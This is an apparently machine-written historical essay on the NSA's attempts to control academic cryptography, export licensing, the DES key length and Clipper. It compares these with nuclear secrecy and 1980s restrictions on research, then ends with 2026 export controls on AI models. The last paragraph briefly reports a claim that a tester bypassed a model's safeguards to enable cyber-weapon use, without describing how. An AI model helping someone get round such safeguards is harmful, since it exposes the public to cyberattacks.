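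The minutes list Inman with officials from Commerce, the CIA, the budget office and other agencies. They also name John Harmon, who signed the Justice Department's 1978 opinion on the arms export rules. Inman asked at the meeting how free speech affected patents on codes, and the group decided that the Justice Department should examine the question.

Commerce gave its new task to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, one of its agencies. Johnson writes that the agency quickly claimed a say in export policy for cryptography and in the government's dealings with academics. The NSA fought both claims in what he calls "guerrilla warfare", and Inman got the Defense Department to back him. In December 1979, according to Walling and colleagues, the chairman of Press's subcommittee asked the secretaries of Defense and Commerce to propose a national policy. By the time Press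 was ready to settle the dispute, the 1980 election had arrived, and he left it to the Reagan administration.

The dispute helped researchers mostly by delaying any common policy. The Commerce Department had not consistently supported open science, as its officials had shown over the bubble-memory conference.

### The Preyer hearings

Richardson Preyer's House subcommittee on government information held hearings on February 28, March 20 and August 21, 1980. Preyer worked under Jack Brooks, who chaired the full Government Operations Committee and whom Johnson describes as the most vocal sponsor of Commerce's claims. The hearings were therefore partly an extension of the fight between the two departments. The *Times* story about Adleman's grant appeared six days after the last session, so it can't have prompted the hearings. Earlier publicity may have mattered more. It had made Davida well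 known, and he testified in March alongside Inman and the historian David Kahn.

The panel discussed whether anyone could stop ideas from spreading. Davida said there was little point in restricting applications while leaving theory free, because cheap microprocessors now made it possible to turn a theoretical procedure into an encryption machine almost overnight. Inman agreed that it would be "extraordinarily difficult to try to police ideas" and did not think regulation could work without the consent of the people it covered. This was a significant public concession, but the hearing probably did not change his mind, since he had been seeking a voluntary arrangement for more than a year.

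In its December 1980 report, the House Committee on Government Operations found no law, policy or regulation that supported the NSA's claims over cryptography research. It also found no evidence that private work on codes was "born classified", or secret from the moment of its creation. In recommendations that did not bind the NSA, the committee urged the NSF to reject the NSA's involvement in its cryptography programmes on national security grounds, and urged the NSA to stop asking authors not to publish while refusing to explain why. But it also praised the NSA for cutting its secrecy orders and welcomed its talks with academics.

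Inman disliked the subcommittee's draft and complained to Edward Boland, the chairman of the House intelligence committee. Boland agreed and told Brooks to consult the intelligence committee in advance on any future matter that affected intelligence operations. Inman had already suggested at the March hearing that Boland's committee, unlike Preyer's, had the access to secrets needed to judge the danger. Researchers had benefited from divisions in the executive branch, and Inman similarly used divisions in Congress.

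### Where publicity failed

Hellman and Whitfield Diffie also campaigned publicly for a longer DES key. In 1976 Kahn lent credibility to the suspicion that the NSA had arranged a secret way into the cipher, and writers around the world repeated it. According to Johnson, the National Bureau of Standards eventually promised to re-evaluate DES every five years, but it did not lengthen the key.

The DES campaign and the grant dispute both set academics against the NSA in the press, but the agencies making the decisions were very different. The Bureau had worked closely with the NSA on the cipher, and business had mostly accepted the shorter key. At the NSF, some staff had said for years that they wanted to keep funding cryptography. The comparison is imperfect, because free speech makes a better newspaper story than key length, but it suggests that coverage usually had much effect only when an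 official was already sympathetic. The main exception is the secrecy order Davida received, where coverage seems to have swayed the NSA's own director.

Publicity also failed to prevent voluntary review. In May 1980, with Kolata attending as an observer, the Public Cryptography Study Group voted 7–1 to consider a system of prior restraint, and *Science* reported on the idea in June. A draft dated September 29, a month after the *Times* had put Adleman's grant on its front page, still described a system that was "largely, but not completely, voluntary". If the NSA and an author disagreed, a committee would advise the agency's director on whether the government should try to stop publication. The group's final plan, in 1981, left the decision to authors and journals, but no one in the record credits newspapers with the change.

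That June the Christian Science Monitor editorial *A 'threat' to free research* warned academics against "so-called 'voluntary' restraint". It noted that an NSF advisory committee also opposed the plan. The committee wanted researchers only to tell the NSA what their papers contained, leaving the agency to take legal action if it wanted to stop one. The NSA still got its voluntary review. By then the critics had few officials left to persuade, because representatives of the universities and scientific societies had negotiated the plan and Hellman had supported it.

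## The controls the NSA kept: export licences, standards and grants

While the NSA was negotiating with professors over their papers, it already had a say over almost every encryption product exported from the United States. It also influenced the government's encryption standard and some research grants. The NSA may have given up trying to control research because it preferred to control products, but that explanation holds only if those controls protected what it cared about most and its officials thought so at the time.

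### How export licensing worked

The United States had two systems of export control. The Commerce Department handled "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as vehicles and copying machines. The State Department handled munitions under ITAR and counted nearly all encryption as a munition, including equipment meant for offices. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that the difference mattered a great deal to sellers. Commerce mostly set limits by product type and group of countries. State approved munitions one export at a time, taking the NSA's advice on cryptography.

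Export approval took weeks or months, often longer than a business would allow for buying even a major computer system. The exporter also had to name the final customer, but many manufacturers sold through dealers, who might not know the buyers or might not want to reveal them.

Congress had recommended in 1969 that Commerce consider whether a buyer could get the same goods elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, updated in January 2001, notes that the arms export law did not require this. An American firm could therefore lose a sale to a Swiss competitor even though the foreign buyer still got the same goods. The report adds that exporters could not ask a court to review the decision to treat a product as a munition.

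Officials first tried to separate military from civilian encryption by strength. This worked badly because a cipher good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message.

Licensing did not stop all sales to foreign governments. Boak says that American companies had begun to compete with the Swiss, supplying machines to governments in Africa, South America and the Middle East and to some oil companies. Even an approved sale may have been useful to the NSA, since it could learn from the application who was buying which machine. Elsewhere in his lectures, Boak says that before codebreakers attack a cipher system, they want to know who uses it, where those users are and how many copies exist. The NSA probably used licence applications in this way, though no source confirms it.

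### Why export limits weakened encryption at home

No law restricted the encryption that Americans could use at home, and the National Academies note that anyone could import it freely. Yet Diffie and Landau argue that export controls limited strong encryption inside the United States, for three reasons. First, the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed products it could export. Second, customers bought encryption as part of other products, and engineers had to design it in from the start, so a firm could not easily sell a plain product and add strong encryption for Americans later. Third, making two versions was expensive, especially when they had to work together, and a stronger American version would show foreign customers that theirs was weaker.

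Suppose, with invented figures, that an American firm in 1993 sells $100 million of office software a year, $55 million of it abroad. The government will quickly approve for export a version with a 40-bit key, meaning a key of 40 binary digits. A version with DES, which has a 56-bit key, would need separate licences for customers the firm can't name.

- If the firm sells only the DES version, it risks most of its $55 million in foreign sales.
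- If it sells both versions, it spends an extra $3 million a year on design, testing and support. Security-conscious Americans bring in an extra $1 million of profit, so the firm is $2 million worse off.
- If it sells only the 40-bit version, it keeps its foreign customers and avoids the extra cost.

If a firm sold only the 40-bit version, its American customers got weak encryption even if they never sent a message abroad. Selling both versions might not have helped a multinational customer much. A New York office with the DES version would have had to fall back on 40 bits to communicate with a Frankfurt office that had the 40-bit version.

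The result depends on how much Americans will pay for security. If the stronger version brought in more than $3 million of extra profit, the firm would make both versions. Diffie and Landau concede that firms would have borne the cost if domestic demand had been great enough. Export controls reduced the supply of strong encryption at home partly because few customers asked for it.

Diffie and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to benefit from looser rules. But *Communications Privacy* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, also found that federal policy limited the use of American commercial encryption and hindered its development.

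This domestic effect probably grew after the dispute over research had ended. Around 1980, American companies exported few cipher devices, and a business could add DES to its existing system by buying a separate unit. The NSA could hardly have known in 1981 that export licensing would later shape the software used in the United States.

### The bargain over the DES key

The NSA could influence products more directly through federal standards. The government's choice of cipher affected what manufacturers built, and other buyers often followed it. Johnson writes that once the NSA had decided to help with the standard, its officials looked for ways to limit the damage. They hoped a single influential standard would drive out competing ciphers, leaving the agency fewer to deal with. They also wondered whether the standard could resist every attack except a massive search through all the keys,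 which an attacker with very expensive equipment could carry out.

The agency wanted a 48-bit key, IBM had 64, and they settled on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so eight extra bits multiply the work of trying them all by 256. The table applies this to the machine Hellman imagined in 1975, which would have cost about $20 million and tried a trillion keys a second. The last column assumes a machine's cost rises in proportion to its speed.

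| Key length | Possible keys | Time for Hellman's machine to try them all | Cost of a machine that could do it in 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits (NSA's request) | 281 trillion | Just under 5 minutes | About $78,000 |
| 56 bits (agreed) | 72 quadrillion | About 20 hours | About $20 million |
| 64 bits (IBM's starting point) | 18 quintillion | About 7 months | About $5 billion |

On average, an attacker would find the key halfway through the search. Hellman's cost estimate was also open to dispute, but the ratios between the rows do not depend on it. Johnson reports that critics at a 1976 conference thought about $9 million would be enough to break DES, while its defenders thought it safe from almost any attack then feasible.

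Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the aim had been to protect individuals and companies from competitors, but not from a country with "a dedicated effort and capability to break the codes". The 56-bit key, which was a compromise, fits that aim quite well. The agency had apparently asked for a 48-bit key, which was weaker than the aim would justify, because by Hellman's figures a large company could have afforded to break it.

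Boak told newcomers in 1981 that the NSA still knew no way to break DES except by trying every key, and that its director had approved the cipher for some classified messages. He also said the agency was not breaking DES. When asked whether it could, he replied, "I don't know; if I did I wouldn't tell you." In July 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key by trying keys one by one. According to Landau, it cost less than $250,000 and succeeded after searching a quarter of the possible keys.

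### The programme to replace DES

The NSA's influence over standards was less secure than the DES bargain suggests. The secret ciphers it began to develop in 1984 would have given it control over both the design and the manufacturers. In September 1984, President Reagan signed a directive that made the NSA's director responsible for approving security standards for government computer systems. The directive also gave the Defense Department a role in protecting its contractors' systems, even when the contractors did no secret work. According to Landau, the NSA described its role as advisory, but the contractors disagreed.

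Congress largely reversed this with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which gave responsibility for civilian standards to the National Bureau of Standards, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NSA was to provide technical advice. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) names the dispute over replacing DES as one of the reasons for the act.

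The NSA recovered some of its influence in 1989 through an agreement with NIST. The two agencies set up a working group with three members from each, and either side could refer a controversial question to the secretaries of Defense and Commerce. NIST wanted a standard for digital signatures and preferred RSA. RSA uses the same mathematics to sign messages and to encrypt them, so an RSA signature standard would have helped RSA encryption spread. Landau says the NSA blocked RSA for this reason. In July 1990, after 18 meetings, two NIST officials complained, "We're not getting anywhere; these issues aren't technical, they're policy." The government adopted the NSA's signature method in 1994.

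Delaying a standard was easier than persuading people to buy a product. In April 1993 the White House announced Clipper, a chip for encrypting telephone calls with a secret NSA cipher. The cipher's 80-bit key made it much stronger than DES, but federal agencies would hold copies of the keys for police with a court order. NIST adopted Clipper as a standard despite receiving 320 comments, almost all hostile and some from other parts of the government. The FBI bought 9,000 Clipper telephones to create a market, but other buyers bought fewer than 8,000.

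The NSA clearly cared about controlling products, but these events came after it had accepted voluntary review, so they can't explain that decision. They also cast doubt on Corrigan-Gibbs's claim that the agency's control over national standards was "near-total". The NSA's influence was strong while a small group of experts was choosing a cipher, but weakened once banks, Congress or telephone buyers became involved.

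### Defence research grants

Corrigan-Gibbs applies the same description to research funding. The NSA had its best success there when Inman got the Office of Naval Research to promise to consult the agency about future grants. But the Office had paid for only part of the RSA work, so even if the NSA had objected, Rivest would probably still have had his funding from the National Science Foundation.

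The NSA may have had similar influence over other military funders, such as DARPA and the Army Research Office. Corrigan-Gibbs notes that such agencies often need not explain why they reject a proposal, which makes the effect hard to measure. Boak's account suggests that the effect was small in 1981. He called government money a "wedge" that nobody had yet driven "with any appreciable force".

The NSA's offer to take over the foundation's cryptography grants would have changed this. The National Research Council reports that the White House decided instead that both agencies would keep funding the field. Researchers could then accept NSA money or look elsewhere. Even a complete veto over military grants would not have stopped them from publishing work funded in other ways.

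### Preference or fallback

Diffie and Landau describe export control as a fallback. In their account, the government failed to gain legal power over research, then soon realised it could still control how widely people used encryption. Corrigan-Gibbs tells a similar story about standards and grants.

The dates don't quite fit either account. Cryptography had been on the munitions list since the early Cold War. The 56-bit key was already in the proposed standard by October 1975, when Hellman wrote to complain about it, a year before he and Diffie published their paper on public-key cryptography. The NSA was also trying to influence the foundation's grants in 1975. It was therefore using all three controls before Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE in 1977. Its attempt to add control over publication failed, but it kept the other three.

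Export licensing was in place throughout the dispute, so it can't by itself explain why the NSA first wanted a publication law and later settled for voluntary review. If export controls had been enough, Inman would have had little reason to draft a statute, object to Adleman's and Rivest's research or spend years negotiating with universities. This makes it harder to argue that the agency freely preferred to control products.

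Boak's lectures are the best evidence from the time. In 1981 he thought export controls had eased the problem of commercial equipment, but he still called academic freedom versus national security the "central issue that continues to fester". He also reported that Inman had "stuck to his guns" in saying that unrestricted research could harm the country.

Boak's reasons also show why export licensing was a poor substitute for control over publication. Licensing could stop a foreign government from buying an American machine, but its engineers could still read American papers and use them to improve their own machines or discover weaknesses in them. Boak noted that many governments had moved to systems of their own design since the Second World War. The NSA could do little about those systems through licensing, and their designers were the people most likely to learn from academic papers.

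A weaker version of the explanation is more believable. An agency may ask for every power it can get and still give up the less important ones first. The NSA defended export licences for almost two decades after accepting voluntary review, and there is no sign that it tried again for a law on publication. According to Johnson, it also helped lift a secrecy order on one of Shamir's patent applications. Perhaps it would have fought harder over papers if American firms had been free to sell strong encryption to anyone.

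The NSA may have held on to export licensing only because it was much easier to defend than control of publication, though. The arms export law already existed, officials could apply it without a public hearing, and the companies it hurt needed the State Department's goodwill for their next application. A publication law would have needed a majority in Congress and would probably have been challenged in court. No known document shows an NSA official arguing that the agency could give up control of papers because it had control of exports. On the present evidence, licensing made the loss of control over papers easier to accept, but there is little reason to think it caused the agency to give way.

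### The licences from 1992 to 2000

The NSA could rely on licensing through the 1980s but had to make more and more concessions in the 1990s. The table draws on Diffie and Landau and the Congressional Research Service.

| Date | What firms could export more easily |
|---|---|
| Early 1990s | Nine types of encryption, including smart cards and some financial uses, which moved from State to Commerce |
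| 1992 | Products using either of two approved ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits |
| Late 1996 | Commercial encryption moves to Commerce; 56-bit products for two years, if the maker promises to develop "key recovery", a way for others to obtain the key |
| 1997 | Products of any key length designed for financial transactions |
| 1998 | 56-bit products to most countries, with no promise about key recovery |
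| January 2000 | Products of any key length to most customers, after one technical review |
| October 2000 | Most products to 23 countries, including the European Union, usually without waiting for the review to finish |

The 1992 limit came from a deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, that pleased neither side. A personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month, too soon to protect a company's product plans. Yet even 40-bit encryption could hinder the NSA if enough people used it. The NSA had to decide within a fraction of a second whether to record a message, and it could not decrypt one that quickly. It could record every encrypted message when few people used encryption, but Diffie and Landau argue that there would be too much to store if even a few per cent of the world's traffic were encrypted.

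Moving encryption export licensing to the Commerce Department in 1996 changed less than it seemed to. The staff who handled the licences moved too, the Justice Department gained a vote on policy, and officials still did not have to consider whether foreign firms sold the same products. By the time the government relaxed the rules for 56-bit keys in 1998, customers around the world wanted 128-bit keys.

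Diffie and Landau argue that the growth of the Internet did most to weaken the controls. It created a large demand for encryption and made software much harder to keep inside a country. Johnson cites a March 1994 study, which counted some 1,952 products in 33 countries, as evidence that DES was already widely used abroad despite the restrictions. The armed forces also wanted to save money by buying commercial software, which they could not do if export rules discouraged firms from making it secure.

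The freedom to publish also helped undermine the product controls. A federal grand jury spent more than a year investigating Philip Zimmermann, whose e-mail encryption program, PGP, used much longer keys than the export rules allowed. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in type that a computer could easily scan. Anyone abroad could buy the book, scan it and have a working product. The government did not try to stop the book, and it dropped the case against Zimmermann without giving a reason. Export licences had been useful to the NSA because machines were harder to send abroad than papers, but the difference was much smaller for software.

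Congress applied the final pressure in 1999, when a bill to loosen the controls cleared five House committees. The Congressional Research Service notes, however, that two of them had rewritten it to be much more restrictive. Landau says the NSA preferred revised regulations, which the administration could word carefully, to a broad new law. In September the administration announced that it would revise the regulations itself. A federal appeals court had ruled in May that licensing encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, and the new rules also helped the government get that case declared moot before a larger panel of judges could rehear it.

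The licences outlasted the dispute over papers by nearly twenty years. Diffie and Landau judge that export controls held back the spread of cryptography for forty of the fifty years in which the government used them. This may overstate the controls' effect. Diffie and Landau also say that encryption was difficult to build into communication systems and brought little benefit until nearly everyone had it. Inman remembered that good systems were available but hardly anyone wanted them. For much of the period, the controls restricted a product with few buyers, and they gave way within a few years of the Internet creating a mass market.

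The government kept some export controls on encryption when it relaxed the rules in 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* says that the government kept a licensing process to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and military organisations. The new rules also kept tighter limits on equipment for protecting large communications networks. Inman had worried about foreign governments as customers in the 1970s, but by 2000 their officials could buy strong encryption in a shop or download it.

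## Nuclear secrets and other restricted research in the same years

The conditions that might explain cryptography's escape were present at about the same time, so its history alone can't show which of them mattered. Other fields had only some of these conditions. People who wrote about nuclear weapons lived under the same Constitution, but Congress had passed a law covering their ideas. Researchers in lasers, microelectronics and new materials faced the same export rules as cryptographers, and the government pressed many of them harder.

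### A law that made ideas secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress overhauled in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material for them, and on using that material to generate energy. Such data are "born classified" and stay secret until the government releases them. *National Security Controls and Scientific Information* (Relyea, 1982), a brief for Congress, noted some doubt about whether Congress had meant to bind private people who worked out such data for themselves. The executive branch maintained that it had.

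Congress relaxed nuclear secrecy in 1954 so that private companies could explore nuclear power. Weapons design, which had no comparable civilian market, stayed secret. This is some of the better evidence that commercial demand can reduce secrecy in a field, although reactors were also less alarming to discuss than bombs.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, was preparing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. According to the trial judge's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren 1979), the magazine sent the Department of Energy a copy and asked it to check the technical facts. The department replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8.

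The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the same information. The government answered that some of it had never been published and that Morland had combined the information in a new way. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the public literature did not reveal the design ideas in the article. Warren sided with the government. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb, some 26 years after the first American test. The magazine's side argued that others would get it eventually, but Warren replied that "time itself may be very important".

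Warren offered the two sides ten days of mediation before a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer. The proposed panel closely resembled the committee that the cryptography study group proposed two years later, except that Warren would bar publication if mediation failed. The two sides did not accept the offer, and on March 26 he issued the injunction. As far as he knew, it was the first of its kind in American history.

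Warren's reasons make it hard to tell how much his ruling depended on the law and how much on the danger. In 1971 the Supreme Court had let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren called a specific statute the "most vital difference" between that case and this one. But he concluded that the likely harm would have justified an injunction even without a statute.

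Pierce identifies six things that the Supreme Court weighs when free speech conflicts with national security:

- the kind of freedom at stake
- the size of the danger
- the President's powers in the area
- whether Congress approved the restriction
- whether government employees or money are involved
- whether the speech reveals classified information

The government had a strong case against Morland on danger, congressional approval and classification, but it had no clear advantage on any of the three against a typical cryptography paper.

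The restraint lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. In a June 1979 recording from Minnesota's public radio network, MPR (1979), the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, described a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter who had meanwhile spent a week looking for the secret in public libraries and written an article on thermonuclear weapons. The reporter had no contact with Knoll's magazine. After a Wisconsin newspaper published information similar to Morland's, the court lifted the injunction. The government gave up and the magazine printed Morland's article in November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's page *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No appeals court ever decided whether the injunction was lawful.

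Even with a statute, an obvious danger and a sympathetic judge, the government kept Morland's article out of print for less than a year. The NSA had none of these advantages. A similar law might have won it some delay, which could have been useful, but a ban in cryptography would have had to hold against dozens of university researchers who already understood the subject. Bethe, by contrast, doubted that anyone outside the government's weapons programmes knew the ideas in Morland's article. The nuclear field may have stayed mostly closed because its experts worked for the government, regardless of what the law said about outsiders.

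Congress was also more willing to extend nuclear secrecy than to create a new kind. In 1981, the year the study group proposed voluntary review, Congress let the Secretary of Energy restrict some *unclassified* information that might help people steal nuclear material or sabotage weapons plants. Violators faced civil penalties of up to $100,000. The Senate Armed Services Committee had added the provision to a budget bill, and Relyea found little record of what Congress intended and was unsure whether the provision covered private citizens. Congress still passed it, but never held a hearing on the NSA's draft law. This was probably because nuclear information posed a visible danger, which Boak thought cryptography lacked. It may also have helped that a nuclear secrecy law already existed.

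### Conferences and foreign students

Around 1980, officials became worried that the Soviet Union was building weapons with American technology, and began to apply the export rules to scientific meetings and visitors. That autumn the Commerce Department warned Cornell University about an Eastern European visitor to its electrical engineering department. Physics Today reported that Cornell would have had to guarantee that he learned only what was already public. The university withdrew the invitation instead. In February 1981 five university presidents expressed "grave concern" about such restrictions in a letter to three cabinet secretaries. The National Academies later printed it as *Letter from Five University Presidents* (1981).

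Later that year the State Department asked the University of Minnesota to keep a visiting Chinese scholar away from unpublished government work, computer designs and source code. The university's president, Peter Magrath, answered that his staff had not been "hired to implement government security actions". In May 1982 customs agents called five Chinese scholars and students from their seats on a plane in New York and took lecture notes, journal articles and tapes of rock music from their luggage. The agents later returned everything.

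The largest incident came in August 1982, at a conference on laser communications and infrared optics in San Diego. Physics Today's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology* describes how the Commerce Department sent a telegram the night before, warning that some talks might break the export rules. The next morning Pentagon officials called speakers to a hotel room and asked whether the Defense Department had paid for their work and whether they had cleared their papers. Speakers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers. One engineer from an industrial laboratory withdrew papers without being told to, because he thought about the penalties and "was scared enough to pull them".

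A year earlier, Justice Department lawyers had advised that the government could not require a licence from a lecturer with no link to a foreign enterprise. That advice did not protect the speakers in San Diego, who were deterred by a vague threat. Joseph Meyer's letter might have had the same effect in 1977 if Stanford had not supported Hellman.

Commercial interest did not protect a field from restriction either. The National Academies pointed out that businesses paid for much of the research in microelectronics and robotics. Yet the Pentagon told university researchers on its microelectronics contracts that the export rules covered their results, and the Commerce Department had already disrupted the bubble-memory conference. At a meeting in New Orleans in February 1983, the organisers cancelled a session on military uses of optical fibres after an Army command called one paper "sensitive".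 The same command did not complain about Hughes Aircraft, which displayed its own fibre-guided system in the exhibition hall throughout the meeting. Displaying a product is not exporting it, but these officials had not stopped restricting papers in order to concentrate on products.

Some applied fields did partly close. The National Academies' *Restricted Classes and Conferences* lists 11 events from August 1982 to January 1986, starting with one in San Diego, though the list is incomplete. Most of the events excluded foreigners from at least some sessions. Seven were about materials, mainly composites. The University of Maryland and the University of California, Los Angeles, each ran a short course on metal composites for American citizens only.

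Cryptographers, by contrast, were meeting freely with foreigners in California in 1981. The source of funding may explain the difference. The officials in San Diego asked first about Pentagon funding, whereas the best-known disputes in cryptography were over grants from the National Science Foundation, which the Pentagon did not control.

### The Academy report and the 1985 directive

The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study of the problem. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, chaired the panel, which reported in September 1982. The panel found a serious overall loss of technology to the Soviet Union, but no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss. Spying, illegal trade, legal purchases of equipment and resale through other countries had done more damage. The panel worried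 less about papers than about know-how, such as the practical steps for making a chip, which a visitor learns by working in a laboratory for months.

The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met four conditions:

1. It was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
2. It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
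3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The third condition would not have suited the NSA well, because many of its codebreakers worried about Third World governments. The fourth made foreign research an explicit reason for openness, an argument that does not appear in the known records of NSA officials.

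For the few projects that met all four conditions but did not justify classification, the panel would have given the funding agency 60 days to read papers and request changes, but no power to require them. This resembled the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers, though the panel doubted that the NSA's arrangement would work in other fields. Inman had suggested something similar for lasers, computers and even crop forecasts. Wallerstein reports that the NSA itself feared a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, because authors sent papers to journals at the same time as to the agency.

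The government took three more years to settle on a policy. Physics Today counted 44 activities in about ten departments and agencies working on export controls in 1983. A White House group disbanded after writing seven drafts without reaching full agreement. The Pentagon then considered three levels of control over papers it had funded, as The Harvard Crimson's *Gagging Research* reported in April 1984. That month the presidents of Stanford, Caltech and MIT warned Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, about such restrictions in a letter. According to Physics Today, DeLauer also thought it "crazy" to restrict unclassified research. The universities had an ally among the officials who funded their work, as they did at the National Science Foundation.

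Scientists could also refuse to cooperate. In 1985 the presidents of 12 scientific associations, with two million members between them, told the Pentagon that they would not present papers at meetings limited to American citizens, according to *US Reverses Policy on Research Rules* (1985). The Harvard Crimson's *Research Battle Leads to Policy Flip* (1985) attributes a Pentagon retreat over its missile-defence programme to pressure from universities that refused restricted research. The universities had government contracts to lose, worth about $120 million a year to Harvard alone, but the Pentagon also needed their researchers.

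President Reagan issued directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, in September 1985. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If national security required control over federally funded research of this kind, agencies were to classify it, preferably before awarding the grant. They could not restrict unclassified research of this kind "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which left the export laws and the Atomic Energy Act in force. Agencies were also to keep reviewing grants for possible classification, which *Physics Today* called a loophole.

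The directive cited the Academy's finding that universities were a minor source of leaks, and said that American science needed a free exchange of ideas. No document in the cryptography dispute links a reason to a decision as clearly. But the directive can't explain that dispute, because the main decisions about cryptography papers had been made by the end of 1984.

### Comparing the fields

| Condition | Hydrogen bomb design | Cryptography | Other unclassified research |
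|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial demand | Little | Expected more than actual | Strong in microelectronics, little in much basic science |
| Legal power over private work | A specific statute | Export rules of doubtful legality | The same kind of export rules |
| Capability abroad | Five countries had the bomb | Growing open research by 1981 | Varied by field |
| Public pressure | Press divided over the case | Press mostly on researchers' side | Protests from universities and societies |
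| Government control over products | Yes | Yes | Yes, for sensitive technology |
| Result | Publication barred for six months | Voluntary review | Some closed meetings; general openness from 1985 |

Commercial demand was probably not necessary for a field to escape control. NSDD-189 covered fundamental research in every field of science and engineering, including many with no customers like the banks. Demand was not enough to prevent interference either, as the bubble-memory organisers discovered. But NSDD-189 set a single policy for all these fields and cited economic security as well as military strength, so fields without business backing may have benefited from the value of fields that had it. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against the importance of demand from banks than against the importance of a general belief that open science made the country richer.

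The contrast with nuclear weapons gives some support to the legal explanation. There, the government had a statute and obtained an injunction within weeks. In the other fields it relied on warnings and contracts, and no known case tested its power to stop an ordinary academic paper. Justice Department doubts alone were a weak protection, because officials could frighten speakers without going to court. Those doubts seem to have helped most when a university or society was prepared to defy the officials' threats.

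Product controls explain little, because the government had them in every field. Building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and rare materials, which are far easier to control than a magazine article, but the government still tried to block the article.

We can't tell from three cases which of the remaining causes mattered. Nuclear weapons research differed from cryptography in the law that governed it, its danger and where its experts worked, and any one of these could explain the tighter secrecy. A field with a secrecy law but no obvious danger, or the reverse, would have been a better test. The cases also weren't independent. Hellman, Rivest and an NSA official all briefed the Academy panel, so the cryptographers' earlier success may be partly why other fields were open in 1985.

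## Publication law and export controls in AI

An American who publishes an AI paper today has firmer legal protection than a cryptographer had in 1978, because the export rules now exempt published research. The protection is weaker for a finished AI model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the export rules to make a company withdraw two models, relying on a legal theory no court had tested.

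### How the rules treat published research

Civilian AI comes under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, not the arms rules that Joseph Meyer cited in 1977. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces its regulations, which also count giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export (a "deemed export").

The regulations generally don't apply to technology or software that anyone can get, for instance in a library or on the Internet. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 Harvard Law Review essay, traces this exception to the First Amendment value of free access to information. The regulations also treat a manuscript as published while its author shows it to foreign co-authors, editors or referees, provided the author means to publish it. This closes much of the gap that Justice Department lawyers found in the 1984 draft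 arms rules.

A second exemption covers fundamental research, defined much as in President Reagan's 1985 directive. By 1995 the arms rules had a version, quoted in *Cryptic Controversy* (Stay, 1997), for university research that scientists ordinarily publish. Commerce's version also covers work outside universities, but not research whose authors have accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. An AI company therefore can't claim the exemption for training methods it keeps secret, though the rules no longer apply to a paper once the company publishes it.

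The Commerce Department would have to rewrite its own regulations to stop an ordinary AI paper, and there is no sign that it has tried. The new rules would face the same objections that government lawyers raised against the arms rules in 1978.

### The rule on model weights

A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and let customers use the models over the Internet. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights.

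In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put model weights on the export control list for the first time. It covered models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, except those whose developers had published the weights. The Commerce Department's reason for the exemption, quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, was that the benefits of publishing weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models".

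Commerce made this decision by weighing benefits against drawbacks, and the word "currently" left it free to change its mind. Officials may also have doubted that they could lawfully stop publication, but they didn't give that as a reason. Open weights escaped control in 2025 for a reason closer to the commercial explanation of the cryptography dispute than to the legal one.

The rule barely took effect. On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, complaining that it would have "stifled American innovation", and told enforcement officials to ignore it. By June 2026, Commerce had not replaced it with any general control on weights.

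### The letter to Anthropic

Commerce can also privately notify a company by letter that a particular export now needs a licence, without issuing a general rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually naming the customers that concern it.

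On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a much broader letter about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing the models anywhere. The letter came with a threat of criminal charges (PYMNTS, *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

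A former White House official said that a tester had bypassed Fable's safeguards and could have used the model to operate a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find.

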